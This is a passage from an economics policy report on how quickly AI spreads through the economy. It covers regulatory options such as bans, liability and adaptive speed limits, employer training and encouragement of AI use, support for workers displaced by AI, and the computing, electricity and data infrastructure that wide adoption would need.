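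The long delays also depend on dangers being slow to appear. If a danger took two years to appear instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in about 11 or 12 years at the lower growth rate. A two-year lag is probably more realistic for mistakes in prescriptions or driving than for damage to education or democracy. We can learn little from the example about the fast account, because it covers growth of only 2.6 and 3.8 percent and the model requires growth to stay below the discount rate. The example also leaves out other countries, which might adopt the technology anyway and export some of the harm.

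Acemoglu and Lensman make a more basic assumption, that people learn about dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption, but they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use. If some dangers appear only in use, as with driverless cars, a complete ban wastes time because no one can discover them while it lasts. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

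Without regulation, firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation while other people bore most of the harm. A tax on use can correct this if the government can set a different rate for each sector. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring high-risk ones until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but unlike the sandboxes in Britain and Utah, it involves no supervised tests.

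### Liability and speed limits

Governments can also let firms adopt AI and make them pay for any harm it causes. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many situations liability after the fact works better than restrictions beforehand. Liability lets firms use what they know about their own products, and it doesn't delay safe products.

Liability works less well when the harm could exceed what the company owns. In the example with an irreversible harm of 400, a company with assets of 50 would lose at most 50. If it received all the benefits, adopting now would be worth 100 − 0.2 × 50, or 90, to the company but only 20 to society. The trial is worth 72 to both, so the company would skip it. Compulsory insurance could fix this if insurers can estimate the risk. Liability cannot address harms that nobody can trace to a particular product, such as a gradual loss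 of skill among doctors.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a policy between a ban and free adoption. In their model, people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear however many people use it. The firm using the technology may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how widely the firm may use the technology at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is also the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

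The proof concerns the worst case, so another policy could do better on average. It also assumes that wider use can't be reversed, which makes caution more valuable than it would be for a chatbot that a state can switch off. But the policy the proof supports would be fairly simple to apply. Utah could let an AI system renew prescriptions for 1,000 patients in the first three months, then double the number every three months as long as serious errors stayed below an agreed rate. The system would reach a million patients in two and a half years, and before each increase, the latest stage would have tested it on about as many patients as all the earlier stages combined.

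## Skills, and workers who must change occupation

Even where the law allows AI and a firm can afford it, people have to know how to use it. A law firm needs lawyers who can tell an AI system what they want and notice when it is wrong. The firm also needs a specialist to connect the system to its files, and a manager to decide what junior staff will do once AI writes the first drafts. If AI takes over much of the work, some staff will need jobs elsewhere, perhaps in another occupation.

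### Which skills are scarce

A Brookings briefing (2026) reports that many workers can't yet use and supervise AI safely, and that there are too few advanced AI engineers. Small firms often can't hire specialists, so they have to train their existing staff.

Managers who can redesign work are probably scarcer still, but vacancy data don't show this because firms rarely advertise for that skill. Even the start-ups in *Mapping AI into Production* found many more uses for AI after seeing how other firms had reorganised. Brookings notes that many small firms in the United States and Britain call AI "not applicable" to their business. Some may be right, but others probably haven't found a profitable use. British firms with the best management practices are far more likely to adopt advanced technologies than those with the worst.

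*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Useful feedback from managers best predicted whether employees saw a clear strategy, so they may be describing good management more than a formal plan. Causation could also run the other way, since people who use AI often are more likely to hear about their employer's plans for it.

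A shortage of specialists may slow AI adoption less in future, because AI agents can already do some integration work and staff in non-technical jobs do some too. A broad supply of ordinary engineers may therefore matter less than it does in Ding's theory. For now, small firms and factories with unusual equipment are probably short mainly of specialists, while larger offices more often lack managers who can reorganise the work.

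### What happens when employers encourage use

The best evidence on employers comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The table compares similar workers in the same occupation.

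| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7 percent where employers did nothing, 18 percent where they only encouraged use, and 28 percent where they encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training. These figures are now two years old, but the differences between employers are still informative. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet it was associated with more use than either a company chatbot or training. Workers who had training or a company chatbot without encouragement also reported smaller benefits than those whose employers encouraged use. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers that provided training or a chatbot without encouragement may have been trying mainly to prevent misuse.

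These comparisons don't prove that encouragement caused the extra use, because enthusiastic employers may attract enthusiastic staff. However, a firm's age, size and productivity were very weak predictors of whether it encouraged AI, so these differences are unlikely to explain the gap in use.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared, even among daily users, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Their employers may have benefited, but the researchers had no company accounts from after 2022 to check this.

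### What training achieves

Short training can increase the use of AI and may improve results. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use one after about ten minutes of training. The training raised use from 26 to 41 percent and grades by 0.27 points, or about a third of a letter grade. Students who had the model but no training did no better than students who had no AI.

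Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training helped mainly by getting more students to use the model, and less by making existing users better at it, though the margin of error is wide. If the whole average gain of 0.27 grade points came from the extra 15 percent of students who used the model, each of them would have gained 1.8 points, or nearly two letter grades. That is a large gain from ten minutes of training, and the sample was small, so chance may have inflated the result.

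Other experiments suggest what to teach. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject, either with ordinary materials or with a language model. Gains depended on how well they could get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Checking matters because workers who learn only to paste in AI's answers unchanged will be easy to replace. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, warns that such pasting may partly explain why inexperienced workers do better in experiments.

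Detailed instructions for using AI can make employees' work worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some pairs had to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript. They produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who used Copilot as they liked. Only 37 of the 165 participants whose behaviour could be classified followed the procedure as intended, and 77 never managed to meet online. In a second task, employees who had learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" wrote more of the very best documents than those who had learned its features. But one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the experiment is weak evidence on both points.

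*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) registers a trial that will test whether training and nudges increase AI use at work, including among employees who have access to AI but don't use it routinely. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey reported in Tech.co's *Study*, 15.9 percent of American workers said their employer offered AI training, while 38 percent said such training was important to them.

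#### Training for a particular industry

People who must change occupation need much longer training, and programmes that prepare them for particular industries get the best results. In the American WorkAdvance trial, four organisations screened applicants, trained them for fields such as health care, manufacturing and information technology, and helped them find jobs. The research organisation MDRC chose at random who could take part. The programmes cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per person and raised average earnings in the second year by about 14 percent, or $2,000. Per Scholas, which trained people for technology support jobs, raised their earnings by about a quarter.

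Year Up gives young adults six months of training followed by a six-month internship. In a randomised trial it raised earnings by roughly $7,000 a year, and the gain lasted several years. The programme cost about $28,000 per person, but employers paid more than half of that for their interns.

These trials may offer little evidence about a 50-year-old accountant who loses a job to AI. They enrolled mostly low-paid people, and WorkAdvance turned away most applicants. An accountant would start from a higher salary, so a job that raises a low-paid worker's income could be a large pay cut for the accountant. The programmes would also be hard to copy nationally, because they depend on close ties with employers who have vacancies.

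### Why faster diffusion needs workers to move

If AI lets an insurer process the same claims with 60 clerks instead of 100, the economy gains the work of 40 people only when they start doing other work. Some can move to other jobs at the insurer. If all 40 remain unemployed, the insurer's costs fall, but the country produces no more than before.

In normal times, 19 percent of unemployed American cognitive workers who find jobs do so outside cognitive occupations, according to Korinek and colleagues. The figure is 28 percent for sales and office workers but 10 percent for managers and professionals. To model this, they assume that a cognitive worker's search for another kind of work is 17 percent as effective as that of someone with experience in it.

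They lower this figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once. If vacancies stayed in their normal proportions, the share of job-finders moving out of cognitive work would drop from 19 percent to about 10 percent in the substantial scenario and 5 percent in the extreme one. Other occupations advertise more jobs in these scenarios, which partly offsets the drop. The 8 and 4 percent figures are assumptions, since AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure them.

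In the extreme scenario, employment in cognitive occupations is 21.5 percent lower by 2030 than in mid-2026, and 17.9 percent of workers who began in those occupations are unemployed. The lost cognitive jobs equal about 13 percent of the whole labour force. Since total unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, other occupations have absorbed workers equal to only about 5 percent of the labour force. In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises only from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

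Wages affect the outcome as much as movement between occupations does. If wages for cognitive work could fall freely in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI. But unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent, and the gain in GDP would be 37 percent instead of 32.

The model can't show whether slow movement between occupations would delay adoption, because Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI use in advance. In practice, slow movement might delay adoption if displaced workers spent less or voted for restrictions, or if firms couldn't hire people for the steps that AI doesn't do.

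AI may also help some people change occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users in Denmark were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, often to technology support or office work. Among those who switched, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than among other employed workers. But they chose to switch, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to people who lost their jobs.

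### Retraining, wage insurance and income support

Governments can help displaced workers in three main ways:

| | Retraining | Wage insurance | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | People who take a course | People who accept a lower-paid job | People with little or no income |
| Obstacle it addresses | Lack of skills | Fear of a pay cut | Lack of money while searching |
| Effect on return to work | Later, but perhaps to a better job | Usually sooner | Often somewhat later |
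| Main weakness | May teach the wrong skills | Doesn't create vacancies | Doesn't teach skills |

Retraining displaced workers has had mixed results. In a large federal trial, offering people money for training through ordinary American job centres barely changed their earnings. The economist Benjamin Hyman found larger gains among workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. He compared applicants for federal aid whose cases went to stricter or more lenient officials. Those who received retraining and extended benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year than the others.

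Wage insurance pays people who move to a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old wage and their new one. Until 2022 the United States offered it to some workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 a year would receive $5,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit, and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. They estimated that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits.

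That makes wage insurance the best value of the three for people who could get another job but hesitate to accept lower pay. According to research that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation. But wage insurance would help much less in the extreme scenario, where wages outside cognitive work are 34 percent higher than without AI and the main obstacle is getting hired. An electrician's apprenticeship, for example, takes about four years, longer than the period from mid-2026 to the start of 2030.

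Displaced workers would then need an income for years, whether or not they were retraining. Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' total income as high as it would be without AI would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent richer. A government probably couldn't set up payments that large within a year or two, so it would be sensible to design them in advance, perhaps with a rule that expands them automatically when unemployment rises.

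### Does support make people less resistant to AI?

People who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to delay it, and protecting their incomes might weaken that reason. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) tested the first part of this argument on 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Managers who watched a two-minute video about AI displacing workers became much less willing to adopt or promote AI. About two in three were less willing than the average manager who had watched a neutral video. A video about AI's benefits for productivity had no clear average effect.

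The experiment measured intentions immediately after the video, so the effect on what managers do is probably smaller. It also didn't test whether a promise of retraining or income support would reassure them. Fear of job loss may not be the most common obstacle among workers. Global Relay's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds* describes an earlier Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which employers' restrictions and a lack of training held back ChatGPT use more than fear did.

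A comparison of Denmark and the United States also gives little support for the claim. Denmark has much more generous unemployment benefits, and its employers can hire and fire about as easily. If income support greatly reduced resistance, Danes should use AI more than Americans do, yet Humlum and Vestergaard describe use in the two countries as comparable. Many other differences between the countries could hide an effect, however.

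Compensation has worked better when it went directly to people who could block a technology. Merritt and colleagues cite research on Pakistani football factories, where workers paid by the piece misled owners about a cutting method that saved material but slowed the workers down at first. In a small follow-up experiment, a bonus of about a month's wages for showing that the method worked led more factories to adopt it. On the American west coast, dockworkers agreed in 1960 to accept new machinery in return for job guarantees and a fund for early retirement.

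In both cases, people received something for accepting a particular change. A national benefit is different because a worker who opposed AI at every step can still claim it. It may still reduce political opposition, but no experiment has shown that it speeds adoption. Fairness and lost output are therefore stronger reasons to help displaced workers than faster adoption is. A firm that wants its staff to cooperate would probably do better to promise them other jobs or a share of the savings.

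### Skills that AI may soon automate

Retraining is risky when AI is improving quickly, since a skill may lose its value before it has repaid the cost of learning it. Let b be the yearly gain from a skill and δ the chance each year that AI makes it worthless. The expected total gain is then

b + (1 − δ)b + (1 − δ)²b + … = b/δ,

ignoring interest and retirement. With figures like those from WorkAdvance, a $6,000 course that raises earnings by $2,000 a year is worth taking if δ is below a third. At 20 percent the expected gain is $10,000, and at 40 percent it is $5,000.

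A longer course is riskier, partly because the student has to wait for the gain. Suppose a four-year degree costs $100,000, including lost earnings, and then raises pay by $20,000 a year. If δ is the chance each year that the skill loses its value, including during the degree, the expected gain is (1 − δ)⁴ × 20,000/δ, which exceeds the cost only if δ is below about 12 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic for most degrees, because graduates also learn things that remain useful when one skill becomes obsolete. Ten minutes of training in how to use AI, by contrast, can pay for itself within weeks, even if the next model makes most of it unnecessary.

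The objection is therefore strong against long, narrow courses and weak against short ones. Lessons in prompting a particular model will probably go out of date fastest, while knowing a trade well enough to notice a bad answer should stay useful for longer. Choosing which occupation to train people for can be hard. Per Scholas did well by training people for technology support, which AI may automate sooner than nursing or electrical work.

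Some American students may already be responding to this risk. Enrolment in computer science has fallen, plausibly because students worry about entry-level coding jobs, though there could be other causes, such as fewer foreign students.

The number of new students can fall faster than total enrolment, because the total includes people who chose the subject years ago. If total enrolment fell by 10 percent and the whole decline came from the two newest of four originally equal year groups, each of those two groups would be 20 percent smaller. The drop in new students would be less steep if some older students had also changed subject or left.

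Students who start a degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030. If AI can do most software work by then, those who chose a subject other than computer science may have been wise. If AI spreads slowly, firms could be short of people to connect it to their systems just as more firms want to do this. A one-year computer science conversion course for graduates in other subjects would reduce this risk, because students could wait to see which skills employers need before paying to learn them.

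## Computing power, electricity and data

Workers who know how to use AI still need computers to run it, electricity to power those computers, and records that a model can read. Governments can help with all three, but some of the most expensive projects benefit the companies that build models more than the hospitals and firms that use them.

### Training models and running them

AI companies use computing power for research, training and inference. Carollo and colleagues describe research as mostly small experiments with new methods, and training as the process that produces the finished model. Inference is running that model to do work for users.

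Wide use of AI depends mainly on computing for inference, because a developer trains a model once but every use requires more inference. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and uses 50 cents of computing per task. Training adds $1 to the cost of each task if users give the model a billion tasks, and 10 cents if they give it ten billion. Inference still costs 50 cents per task, and ten times as many tasks need ten times as much of it. A company without enough chips for that has to raise prices, limit use or make customers wait.

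The largest developers still use much of their computing to improve their models. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025 and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference. But Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. For AI as a whole, energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), quoted in currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*.

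### From chips to users

Before anyone can use a model, manufacturers have to make the chips, a company has to install them in a data centre, and a utility has to supply the electricity. Chips are scarce partly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which they need to pass data to the processor very quickly. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA expects this shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

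Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to the kind AI needs, which makes memory for phones and laptops scarcer too. This helps explain the price rises that Carollo and colleagues found. Even firms that never use AI then pay more for computers. For example, if a $1,000 laptop contains $100 of memory and the price of memory doubles, the laptop would cost about $1,100.

Money has been easier to find. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and the IEA expected their investment to rise a further 75 percent in 2026. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. The IEA warns that these sums are now too large for the companies to fund themselves, so construction could slow if investors lose confidence.

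Electricity takes longer to arrange than buildings or chips. American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. An insurance executive quoted there expects 50 to 60 percent of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers want. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity but has trouble getting it where it is needed.

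Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating electricity from gas on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce, so this may not be faster.

These shortages haven't stopped AI from getting cheaper. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. However, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models became larger and did more reasoning on each question.

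### How much computing wide use would need

In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, the share of all work instances done with AI rises about 8.6-fold, from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 12 percent at the start of 2030. Their model doesn't separate computing from other capital, so the rough calculation below is not theirs.

Suppose first that AI keeps doing the same kind of work to the same standard. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Over three and a half years, that is 3^3.5, or about 47-fold. Compared with mid-2026, AI work in 2030 would need

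8.6 / 47 ≈ 0.18

times as much computing. Existing capacity would be more than enough, and it would still be enough if the computing needed for a given result fell only 1.85-fold a year.

AI agents can reverse this conclusion because they work in many steps and usually reread all their earlier work at each one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens in total. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on eight models on 500 software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code. The computing needed rises by less, because a system can store and reuse some of its work on text it has already read. But the IEA finds that demanding uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

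If agents do a share f of AI work in 2030, and an instance done by an agent takes k times as much computing as an ordinary one, the computing needed is

0.18 × [(1 − f) + f × k].

The table gives the result as a multiple of the computing AI work uses in mid-2026, assuming agents do none of that work yet.

| Share of AI work done by agents in 2030 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
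| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 9.3 | 92 |

Computing capacity might grow about sixfold over the same period. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is a 2.2-fold rise in three and a half years if growth is steady. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that computing per unit of power has been rising by about a third a year. If that continues, it will rise 2.8-fold over the period. If agents did half of AI work and used 100 times as much computing per instance, demand would exceed this capacity by about half.

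The table probably overstates the shortage, since agents already do some work. If they did 5 percent of AI work in mid-2026 and k were 1,000, they would already use nearly all of its computing. Raising their share to 50 percent would then take 1.8 times as much computing, not 92 times. Agents could also become less wasteful. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's most expensive run on a given problem typically cost twice as much as its cheapest, and that the expensive runs were not reliably more accurate.

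Demand could also be higher than the table suggests, because firms may want better results instead of the same results at a lower price. If every firm always used the best model and the cost per instance rose threefold a year, the total bill in 2030 would be about 400 times the bill in mid-2026. Firms would more likely use cheap models for most work and save the best ones for difficult tasks.

### Records, identity and payments

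More computing power doesn't help a clinic whose records are on paper. AI can read most scanned pages, but someone still has to decide whether two files with slightly different names belong to the same patient. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI, and scattered data and worries about privacy and security also held them back.

Shared data formats reduce the work of connecting systems. A hospital with 20 systems needs 190 links to connect every pair directly, but only 20 if all the systems use one format. AI agents can write links with little effort, so this advantage is smaller than it used to be. But a shared format also defines what the data mean, for example whether "admission date" is the day a patient reached the emergency department or the day they moved to a ward.

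Agents that act for people also need secure ways to identify themselves and pay. An agent that has its owner's password can do anything the owner can. It would be safer to give the agent its own credentials, which the owner could cancel at any time and limit to, for example, $500 of spending with listed suppliers. Payment fees matter too, since a 30-cent card fee rules out buying a piece of data for 5 cents. India already has national systems for digital identity and cheap instant payments, though they were designed for people rather than AI agents.

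Broadband is a smaller obstacle for office work, because even a slow connection can carry a page of text, which takes only a few kilobytes. Video and factory machines need much more capacity. According to CSIS, China's two largest network operators have installed more than 30,000 private networks, each of which can connect the equipment on a single site.

### Who gains from each policy

| Policy | Users | Model developers |
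|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and grid connections | Lower prices and fewer limits on use | More computing for training and inference |
| Public computing capacity | Little, unless it runs models for them | Useful to universities and small companies |
| Open data standards | Systems that cost less to connect | Easier sales, and sometimes more training data |
| Use of foreign cloud services | Quick access, but a risk of losing it | Chips to rent, but stronger competition |

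#### Permits and grid connections

Faster grid connections help both users and developers, but grid operators have to work out which projects are serious, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. By August 2026, Texas faced requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts of connections (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid in 2023.

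The governor of Texas ordered an audit of the queue and paused permits for data centres. Regulators and industry experts warned that delays to major projects, including transmission lines, could cause blackouts and hold back other industries (Cobler, 2026, *Texas' data center, transmission line pauses could be risky*). State regulators resumed reviewing permits in November (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). A large deposit, refunded when the data centre opens, would discourage mainly speculative projects, whereas a pause delays serious ones too.

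Grid operators can also connect data centres sooner if their owners agree to use less power when supplies are short. Suppose a grid is under strain for 100 hours a year. A data centre that halved its power use in those hours would lose about 0.6 percent of its yearly computing, and might open years earlier. Training can usually pause for a few hours, and a company with several sites can send users' requests to another site.

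Making such cuts compulsory is harder. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., planned to cut power to large users without matching new generation. Federal regulators rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' powers and seemed discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed reviewing requests from large users and power plants together within a year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

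Data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and supplies 100 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is 10 cents. If data centres use another 10 billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has room for them, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.1 cents. If they require new plants and lines that add $3 billion a year, and all customers share the expense, it rises to 11.8 cents. If the utility builds those plants and lines but the data centres never open, it rises to 13 cents.

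*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) compares American states and countries in Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024 and finds that growth in electricity demand didn't necessarily raise prices. That period ended before most of the current data-centre boom, so the finding may not hold where supply is now tight. Osmonbekov cites a projection that data centres will use nearly 12 percent of American electricity by 2030. Regulators can protect other customers by making data-centre developers pay for the equipment their projects require, even if they later cancel them.

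#### Public computing and data standards

Public computers are too small to compete with those of the largest companies. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A public computer can still help universities test models and small companies build specialised ones. Epoch AI points out that developers behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work, and skip many expensive experiments. But if a government mainly wants schools and clinics to use AI, it would probably do better to pay to run existing models than to train its own.

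Open data standards cost much less than data centres and help users most directly. A government can require them when it buys software, so that a supplier of hospital software, for example, has to let other systems read a patient's records with the patient's permission. Suppliers may resist, because customers who can move their records easily can more easily switch to a competitor.

#### Foreign cloud services

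Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most countries that want to adopt AI quickly will have to rent some of that computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. *How governments are driving AI adoption for economic growth*, a summary of a Google report, recommends that public agencies use cloud services before buying their own servers, and says not every country needs its own data centre. Google sells cloud services, but the advice seems sound for most office work, since a request can cross a continent in a fraction of a second.

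A domestic data centre protects a country if an undersea cable breaks. But if a foreign company runs the centre, the risk of a cutoff remains, and that company's government could also demand data. As with models, most users could probably protect themselves more cheaply by being ready to switch supplier. A hospital that keeps its records in a standard format and has already tested a second supplier might switch within days, while one whose records work only with its current supplier's software could need many months.
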